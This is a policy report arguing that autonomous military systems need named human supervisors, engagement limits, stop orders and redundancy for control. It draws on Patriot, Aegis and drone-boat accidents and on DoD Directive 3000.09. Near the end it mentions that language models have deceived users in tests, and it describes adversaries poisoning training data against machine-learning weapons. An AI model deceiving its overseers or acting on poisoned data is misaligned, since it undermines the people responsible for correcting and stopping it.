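# Redundancy and Human Supervision in Military Doctrine for Autonomous Forces

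## What do redundancy and retained supervision mean?

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to scout, carry supplies, jam radios and attack. A person steers the simplest ones by radio the whole way. Software now does more of that work. It plans routes, keeps drones from colliding, recognises vehicles in camera images and, in some weapons, picks a target and strikes it. In this report, a machine is autonomous when it carries out a task without a person directing each step. An autonomous drone can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio, and one person can send out dozens, but it can also attack the wrong thing with nobody controlling it.

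Retained supervision and redundancy are two principles for limiting that danger. Retained supervision means that an identified person can monitor an autonomous system, change its task and stop it, within stated limits. The person is identified so that several officers do not each assume that another is watching. Because no supervisor sees everything, the limits specify the area, period and delay for which the supervision holds. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a necessary function, so that losing one does not mean losing the function. Examples include a second radio and a second officer with the authority to call off an attack.

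Governments are already building autonomous forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the US military intends to put its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027. The mission in the memo is largely to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. Those building such a force need to decide early who will supervise it.

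### Command, swarms and domains

Command and control is the authority, people, procedures and communications by which a commander directs forces. When an officer orders a company to hold a bridge until dawn, the order is command. Control is the work that follows, in which staff track the company's position, radio operators pass its reports back, and somebody tells the artillery not to fire on the bridge. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British Ministry of Defence, treats command and control as a "socio-technical system", meaning people and equipment together. Supervision should be understood the same way, because even a perfect radio link is not enough if the person at the far end is asleep or lacks the authority to stop what is on the screen.

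Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to choose how to do it. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0, Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, held that a commander who keeps intervening in person takes on more tasks than one person can fulfil. The publication's modern example is the "thunder runs" of 2003, when American armoured columns drove into Baghdad. David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, credited senior officers who made their intent clear and then trusted subordinates to respond to events. Black and colleagues, however, cite analysts who consider mission command more myth than reality in most NATO militaries.

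Parts of this idea transfer well to directing machines. In the U.S. Army version, a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility, and the tightness of control varies with the job. A river crossing that several units must time together gets tighter control than a pursuit. Other parts transfer badly. The Prussian method expected a subordinate to depart from earlier guidance when the commander's purpose required it, and a machine allowed to do that would have no firm limits on its use of force. Ray, Forgey and Mathias (2020), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions*, quote a more usable account from the military writer Andrew Massie. Whoever delegates sets bounds, and a subordinate who nears a bound reports back for guidance, so "supervision is inherent in any command relationship". On that reading, retained supervision is a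 normal part of command, but engineers have to build into a machine the reporting back that human subordinates do by habit.

A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another and receive tasks as a group. For example, eight drones searching a bay form a swarm if, when one crashes, the other seven divide its search area among themselves. A swarm can have from three drones to thousands, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a primer from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Flying many drones at once does not by itself make them a swarm. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, objects to the routine use of the term for mass Russian attacks with Shahed one-way drones.

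Practice falls some way short of the definition. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans a route for each drone so that none collide. The drones then fly without GPS through enemy jamming, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. This arrangement is group tasking, though most of the coordination seems to happen in the route planning rather than among the drones. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes current technology in general as one operator running several platforms, and finds no swarming on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

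Multi-domain operations combine actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. For example, a satellite finds a warship, a cyber unit disrupts the network that feeds its air defences, and a battery ashore fires the missile. Every step depends on messages arriving. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) records the complaint that nearly all such operations presuppose assured communications, and the US Army's reply that its war games against strong opponents already assume broken and intermittent links. Even if the Army is right, its reply concerns whether the force can still fight and leaves open whether anyone can still stop it.

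### Three degrees of human involvement

Debates about autonomous weapons focus on what role a person keeps. At one end, the weapon may find and track potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, but it engages only targets an operator has selected. US policy calls this a semi-autonomous weapon system, and many writers say the human is "in the loop". In the middle, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. This is called an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, or a human "on the loop". At the other end, nobody takes part after activation.

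The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) treats the supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon system because the machine selects the target. It differs from other autonomous weapons in that its operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the missile lands four seconds after launch and the operator needs ten to understand the screen, the operator cannot stop it in time and the weapon is in practice unsupervised.

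The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains that once a weapon at that far end is active, it strikes when sensor readings fit a general target profile. The user has therefore approved a description, such as "vehicle with this radar signature", and cannot know in advance which object will match it.

Three degrees are a simplification. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a five-step scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that distinguishes between a person choosing from a program's list of targets and a person approving the one target the program has chosen. Both count here as selection by a person, though approval can become automatic. Three degrees are enough for most purposes, as long as they are understood to describe a particular use of a weapon and only loosely the weapon itself.

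Anduril, an American company, makes Altius drones that can be used with different degrees of human supervision. The airframe and sensors stay the same, while the standing orders and a few software settings differ. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an Altius can carry out the whole sequence from search to strike, which would allow use with no human involvement after launch. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call when the drone finds a possible target, which puts the human "in" the loop. Nobody has reported an Altius being used without supervision, so that case is based on what the drone can do. Older weapons also vary in this way. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original US policy, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023)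 that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defences each have modes with different levels of autonomy.

Orders are less effective in the other direction. A commander can use a capable weapon more cautiously only if it carries a link through which a person can see and intervene. A weapon's degree of autonomy can also change in flight without anyone deciding that it should. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen by scouts twenty minutes earlier. The attack is semi-autonomous because a person has selected a specific group of targets. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, they are choosing the targets themselves, and the approval covers a formation that no longer exists. The example supports the more general claim by Wood, Robbins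 and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, that context and limits of use usually matter far more than the system itself in judging whether a use is permissible.

### Supervising an attack, a mission and a force

An invented coastal force illustrates the remaining distinctions. It has 48 aerial drones in six groups of eight, six uncrewed boats and one crewed air-defence battery. It guards a stretch of shore against a landing while the enemy jams its communications. Its numbers are not evidence about real forces.

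The operator of a group of eight armed drones over the water could have orders to mark each vessel before any drone strikes. The orders could instead allow the drones to strike any landing craft in the area unless the operator halts them, or the group could go out with no link to the operator. These are the three degrees again, each applied to a single attack. Supervision at this scale means seeing one target and approving or aborting one strike, often within seconds.

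Supervising a mission is slower and broader. The supervisor checks whether the group is still doing the right job and decides whether to recall it, for example because it has strayed towards a fishing harbour or the landing craft have turned back. The main tools are engagement limits, which set where and when a system may use force, against which types of target, and in how many attacks. Much of the human judgement therefore comes before launch. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) accepts that people can exert control at the point of activation, when a commander decides to use a particular weapon for a particular purpose, so long as that commander understands the weapon and the surroundings well enough. Under US policy, a weapon should likewise finish within the intended time and area, or else break off or request operator input. Scharre reads the policy as barring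 the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography.

Somebody must also supervise the force as a whole, though that person may never see a target. This supervisor needs to know how many groups are active at once, whether two of them are converging on the same ship, whether the boats and the battery have the same information about who is friendly, and whether a ceasefire has begun. The typical tool at this level is the stop order, a command that ends or suspends the use of force by one system or a whole group.

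Supervision at one level does not provide supervision at another. Six operators could each approve every strike by their own group and still sink a ship that had surrendered to the battery ten minutes earlier. A commander with a reliable stop order for all 48 drones cannot catch one drone's mistake about one boat if nobody is watching that drone. Claiming that a force is "under human control" therefore means little unless we know which of these levels a person controls, and how quickly. Staffing also depends on this, because fan-out, the estimate of how many machines one person can supervise at once, will be far lower for someone who must judge each strike than for someone who watches a mission.

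### Two purposes of redundancy

Military planners value redundancy mainly because it keeps a force fighting. Ray and colleagues anticipate swarms with "self-healing networks" that respond to enemy action, and widely spread machines that cooperate in sensing and attack. The coastal force has plenty of this kind of redundancy. If the enemy shoots down a whole group, 40 drones remain, and the other groups can spread out to cover the gap.

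Redundancy can also keep a force under control, but the number of drones hardly matters for that purpose. If each of the six groups has a one-in-ten chance of destruction on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of losing all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. But if all six receive their orders through one relay mast, and the enemy has a one-in-ten chance of jamming it, the chance of losing supervision of the entire force is one in ten. Buying another 48 drones would not change that chance, and it would double the number of armed drones that nobody can reach if the mast is jammed.

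A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event disables several supposedly separate backups at once. A second radio mast, for example, helps only if the same jammer cannot silence both. Jamming is only one possible source. The U.S. Department of Defense lists software errors, spoofing, supply-chain tampering and human mistakes among the causes of failure. If 48 armed drones run the same faulty recognition software, they can all make the same error. GAO also warns that a hacker could redirect a drone swarm, and each extra drone would then add to the harm.

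Redundancy for control therefore consists of a second supervisor with real authority, a radio path on other frequencies, and an onboard timer that ends permission to attack. It also includes lost-link behaviour, which is what a system is programmed to do when it can no longer communicate with its supervisor. Black and colleagues call for such fallback modes in command systems generally, because a capable enemy will attack those systems.

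The two purposes can work against each other. Suppose the engineers of the coastal force build a self-healing network, in which any group that drops out passes its targets to the rest. This protects the force very well against enemy fire. But unless the software distinguishes a group that the enemy has destroyed from one that a supervisor has halted, the other five groups will take over the targets of any group ordered to stop.

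## Why should armed systems not operate wholly unsupervised?

Most knowledge about weapons that select their own targets comes from air defence. Missiles arrive too fast for a person to calculate each interception by hand, so armies and navies automated much of the job decades ago. The best-documented accidents since then happened with crews at the controls. These accidents are only indirect evidence about unsupervised weapons, and how much they prove depends on what the crews could see and could have stopped.

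### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, launchers and control stations that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, considered its software too "brittle" for that airspace, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army grew less cautious after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles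 and the Army was pleased with the results.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The descending jet fitted the software's criteria, which were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer automatically with a friendly code, but received no answer. The crew had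 about a minute to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

Several checks that could have saved the Tornado's crew had already failed. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted IFF code but had not loaded the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The RAF board of inquiry thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also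 found that a short delay would probably have been enough to save the aircraft, since the Tornado's path was changing and the software would have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody died. By then commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot launch, and had crews keep the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode.

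That precaution contributed to the next death. On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala, as CBS News reported. By Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to White's aircraft. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged. On either account, nobody in the chain knew that the target was a friendly aircraft.

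The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected, with eight confirmed hits and one probable. The other two of the system's eleven engagements were of friendly aircraft. The board blamed the IFF system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and the weak connections between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also blamed a largely automatic operating method, which suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the crews of 2003 faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. With 60 batteries watching that many flights, even a very unlikely error was going to occur somewhere. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

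Hawley is less hopeful about operators. People are poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within a minute, and they come to over-trust it after it has worked well for a long time. Hawley therefore considers an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. The Tornado case supports this, because a supervisor who sees only the label the software assigned has very little basis for judging whether it is right.

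But the software made the initial mistake in both shoot-downs, so they don't suggest that Patriot would have done better alone. Supervision also worked at a higher level. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. Nobody could have given that order to an unsupervised force with the same fault.

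### How Aegis crews limit automatic fire

Aegis is the combat system that links radar, computers and missiles on many US Navy warships. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classes Aegis and the Patriot missile system as human-supervised autonomous weapons. Both have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators, but operators can quickly retake control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

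Naval crews can also shape an automatic response before it is needed. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals that is not specific to Aegis, describes people entering "doctrine" into a ship's combat system, meaning settings that select and adjust its automated reactions to particular threats and surroundings. This is finer control than Patriot crews had in 2003, when, according to Hawley, automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

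Setting conditions in advance lets people make judgements when they have time to think. How well this works in combat is harder to know, because the public evidence on Aegis practice is thin and partly discouraging. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites congressional auditors who examined Aegis tests in the 1980s. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to begin when aircraft left the range. Passing such tests therefore showed little about how crews would supervise the system when surprised.

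### Drone boats that nobody could stop

In June 2025, support vessels were towing uncrewed boats out of a Californian harbour for a US Navy test, with the boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a command that released the lock on its autonomy mode. The software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, was set to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, including the vessel towing it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled...* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, has the fullest account of the incident.

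The drone boat sped off while still tethered to the towboat, swung from side to side in front of it and capsized it. The drone then turned back and accelerated towards the towboat, whose captain was now in the water. Another towboat's captain drove in between, and a third crew pulled the first captain out without serious injury. The incident lasted three minutes, and the first captain never had any means of taking control of the drone.

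The Navy told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. David Jeans (2025) of Reuters quotes a source who also blamed software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. The engineers' remedy was a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of each boat's current mode.

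Jeans also revealed a collision at another test a few weeks later. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed. It is not publicly known whether anyone had a way to stop it. The Pentagon's innovation unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

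Tests are meant to expose such faults, so two accidents are poor evidence of how often a mature boat would fail. The June accident is more useful as evidence about supervision, because the captain could see exactly what the boat was doing but could not send it commands, and the operator who could was on the dock.

### Why testing will not remove every failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies produce "normal accidents", which follow from the structure of the system. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with no slack, so a small fault spreads before anyone can contain it. *Machine Failing* explains that tight coupling calls for a central authority that can act at once, while complexity calls for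 people on the spot who understand what is going wrong, and that organisations struggle to provide both.

White's death fits the theory well because it took a combination of radar interference, a standby procedure that commanders had added for safety, an ambiguous order and a seeker that locked on to whatever was there. A missile-warning alert in 1979 was similar. The United States began preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack that was not happening, after training data entered the warning computers at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station.

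*Machine Failing* disputes how much the theory explains. The weakness of Patriot's IFF was well known before 2003. A timing error was also known before it stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in 1991. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The paper traces such failures to development years earlier, when contractors build software to a fixed specification and soldiers test it only after the design has become too expensive to change. A third school emphasises organisations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Hawley, who accepts Perrow's term for the Patriot shoot-downs, would like air-defence units to resemble those organisations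 and says they do not.

This disagreement matters much more for how to buy weapons than for whether to supervise them. If Perrow is right, no amount of testing will find every dangerous interaction. If *Machine Failing* is right, better development would find many more, but armed forces have often failed to do it. Either way, weapons will reach the field with faults that people discover only in use, and somebody needs to be able to stop the weapons when that happens.

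Tight coupling also makes supervision harder, because harm can mount quickly before anyone sends a stop order. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) bases its case against unsupervised weapons on that delay. As the technology site Gizmodo summarizes it, the controller of a semi-autonomous weapon can shut it down when it begins to fail, whereas an autonomous weapon could do far more damage before a person can intervene.

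If N machines share a fault, each makes r wrongful attacks a minute, and a supervisor needs T minutes to notice and stop them, they can make roughly N × r × T wrongful attacks, unless they run out of ammunition first. Suppose each aerial drone in the invented coastal force carries four small munitions and can release one every five minutes, and faulty software classifies fishing boats as landing craft. If one group of eight drones has the fault and the supervisor halts it after ten minutes, there could be 16 wrongful attacks. If all 48 drones have the fault, there could be 96, or 192 if nobody can stop them.

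Supervision is only one way to reduce the damage. In the same calculation, loading one munition per drone would cap the total at 48 without a supervisor. Someone who expects little of human operators could accept Scharre's reasoning but prefer strict engagement limits to supervision. But people set those limits in advance, for situations they have imagined. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, stayed within its rules of engagement.

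### Deception, responsibility and escalation

An enemy will look for inputs that make a weapon misbehave. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in 2026 that modern AI makes this easier. Engineers can trace why a rule-based system such as Patriot or Aegis behaved as it did. A machine-learning system learns its decision rules from training data, and when conditions differ from that data, its outputs can be confident but wrong, with no warning to the operator. An enemy can corrupt the data, disguise targets or feed false signals to the sensors. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre adds that enemies could plant false data in the environment like "cognitive land mines".

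People can be deceived too, but a supervisor with a separate source of information may notice when sensor readings no longer match the situation. This argument for supervision is much weaker if the supervisor sees only what the deceived software displays.

Responsibility is a legal matter as well as a moral one. In 2019 the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force. Responsibility requires an identifiable person who decided to use the weapon and understood what it was likely to do. That person need not be able to interrupt every attack. A commander who launches a guided missile is answerable for it even though nobody can call it back, and the 2021 CNAS paper rejects the idea that accountability requires a power to intervene at each step.

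Naming a supervisor can also shield everyone else, since a supervisor who lacks the time or information to intervene is there mainly to take the blame. After White's death, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

A mistaken attack can also start or widen a war. *Machine Failing* describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. The 1979 alert ended as a near miss only because there was time between the warning and any launch. Machines that respond to one another's attacks within seconds would remove that time. Leaders in a crisis may also need to pull back forces that are working perfectly, because a negotiation has started or an opponent has backed down, and better target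 recognition would not give them that ability.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, published by the US National Defense University, raises the separate worry that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. That may well be true, but it applies equally to drones under close human control, so it is not a reason for supervision.

### People also kill by mistake

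On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant vessels. Its radar operators mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis supplied correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as a departing airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

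In this case, people made the error even though the machine was right. *Machine Failing* traces part of the error to the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads during a fight. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had demanded an indicator for this in the 1970s but lost the argument. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have been given data for a descending plane.

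More recent cases also show human operators attacking the wrong targets. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes a crewed cruiser's attack on an American jet in late 2024 to many problems, some of them systemic. According to the 2021 CNAS paper, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and human operators made most of those mistakes.

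Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision to kill. Software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but Ramos argues that in close combat on the ground, a person has to judge intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. This is a reasonable claim about what today's machines cannot do, but the Ranger case does not support it, because a trained leader weighed every available report and still chose wrongly. Together with Vincennes, the case is a strong argument for giving people better information, but not for removing the person who can call a halt, since a supervisor can have the machine's help and still be able to order a stop.

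Taking the reply further, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not fire first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge. NSCAI, a US government commission on AI, similarly concluded that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law if people design, test and use them properly. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues more broadly that diplomats should concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks and treat human control as one means of doing so.

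CNA is right to judge weapons by their results. If an unsupervised weapon reliably killed fewer of the wrong people than a supervised one, requiring a human check would lead to more of those deaths. But armed forces would need evidence of this from conditions like those of the next war, and the Patriot record shows how an average can mislead. Patriot made nine successful interceptions and received a favourable overall assessment, but the same automatic methods also killed allied aircrew. A weapon can perform better than people in most situations and much worse in unfamiliar ones. Arkin's argument therefore applies mainly to who should make ordinary decisions, and there is still good reason for someone to be able to stop the weapon when something unusual happens.

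### Speed and rivals

Human operators sometimes cannot keep up with an attack. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he thinks it must operate almost autonomously against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot. In 2003, the Air Force ordered that Patriot not fire without its permission. That permission would often have come too late to stop a missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

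ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exclusions for time-critical defences and a waiver for commanders. The exclusions deal sensibly with missile defence, but the five seconds are harder to justify as a safeguard. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the crew of the Vincennes about four, and both misjudged their targets. Five seconds might be enough to cancel an attack that is obviously mistaken, but judging an ambiguous one takes longer and requires information from a source other than the weapon.

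The objection from speed also applies only to approving every shot. A commander still has time to decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off, and over what area to use it. ARI considers lost communications an even stronger case for autonomy than speed, but points out that they also cut off the person who could correct an error.

Rivalry adds pressure to reduce human supervision, because a force that required human approval for each shot might lose to one that did not. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* warns that the United States may face opponents who accept no such constraints and automate their attacks more completely. Scharre describes how this could escalate until nobody can effectively supervise either side, as massed drones overwhelm human defenders and the defenders automate in response.

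That is a serious argument for automating some tasks, but a weaker one for giving up the power to stop a weapon, because an army's weapons are no less dangerous to its own aircraft and civilians when the enemy is reckless. During the 2003 Iraq war, the American military lost the use of its main missile defence because of the system's own errors. Scharre also thinks that bureaucracy, slow procurement and resistance to change are slowing the Pentagon's adoption of AI, rather than policy and ethical worries.

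The same considerations arose in a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. As Scharre reported in March, the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance and of autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill. Anthropic sued the Trump administration that month.

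Each side had a real concern. Commanders cannot easily plan around a tool if its supplier may forbid a use, and in a democracy there is a case for elected officials, rather than a company, deciding how to fight lawfully. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. Scharre notes that language models can invent facts and that some have deceived their users in tests. Neither position would settle how to supervise a weapon, because prohibiting a use by contract does not give an officer the means to halt a drone, and a military with unrestricted access to a model still has to build those means itself.

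### Where supervision is always needed

The arguments from hidden faults, escalation and responsibility apply to every armed system. Any weapon may have a fault that testing missed, any war may end while weapons are still active, and somebody should answer for sending them. These arguments support supervising the mission and the force through a named commander, engagement limits and a stop order, but they do not show that a person must watch each attack.

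The US Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-sea mine that entered service in 1979, sat anchored to the sea floor, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one without human involvement. The 2021 CNAS paper describes the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Requiring a person to approve each launch would have achieved almost nothing, but a minefield that nobody can switch off is still dangerous after a ceasefire.

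Whether someone should also supervise each attack depends on how likely the weapon is to meet something it should not hit, and how quickly the situation can change. Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but should not make the decision in close ground combat. This distinction is useful, but it underestimates the risk in the air, and who else is in the area matters more than the type of environment. The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner were all flying in airspace that friendly or civilian aircraft were using heavily.

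The risk of leaving a weapon unsupervised also depends on how large an area it searches and for how long. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition designed to hunt mobile missile launchers over an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but defence officials declined to field it because they considered the risk of mistaken attacks too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

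## What do current rules and doctrine require?

The officials who declined to field LOCAAS had no dedicated policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued one in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole American military, but it is an internal policy rather than a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

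### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a weapon

The directive's central rule is that people who command or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The glossary defines "operator" and "fielding" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment", which leaves room for very different arrangements. In the invented coastal force, an operator who inspects each vessel before a drone strikes it is exercising judgment. A commander who never sees a target also exercises judgment by studying the shipping reports, concluding that only landing craft will be in a certain bay for the next hour, and sending eight drones to attack whatever they find there. Whether that level of judgment is appropriate depends on how good the shipping reports are, and the directive leaves the people who approve and use the weapon to decide.

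The directive's rules on limits are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive has no separate clause on lost communications, so a drone that needs this input but cannot reach an operator must end the engagement.

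Engineers can build limits on time and area into a system with a clock and navigation. Other constraints are harder to build. If the commander assumed that there would be no fishing boats in the bay, the drones can respect that assumption only if their software can recognise a fishing boat. Limits on time and area also don't prevent mistakes within them, such as a Patriot battery shooting down a friendly jet in the airspace it was guarding.

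The interface must show operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself. It must also report the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An on-screen warning that readied launchers would fire by themselves might have prevented Lieutenant White's death in 2003.

An operator can turn off a launcher's automatic mode and still have no way to stop a missile already in the air. For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to a general stop order, but it does not specify who holds that power, how quickly it must take effect, or whether it must reach every machine in a group.

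None of these rules requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and the directive sets out how officials approve such weapons instead of forbidding them. The rules also do not require someone to supervise every weapon. Operator-supervised weapons are only one type of autonomous weapon in the glossary, and unsupervised weapons can go through the same review. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

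The Pentagon also openly accepts some risk. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out missions, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or unarmed platforms. A new version of the CAPTOR mine would presumably need no approval under it. Uncrewed boats without weapons are also exempt, although an uncrewed boat can cause harm without firing anything, as one did when it capsized a towboat in California.

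### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

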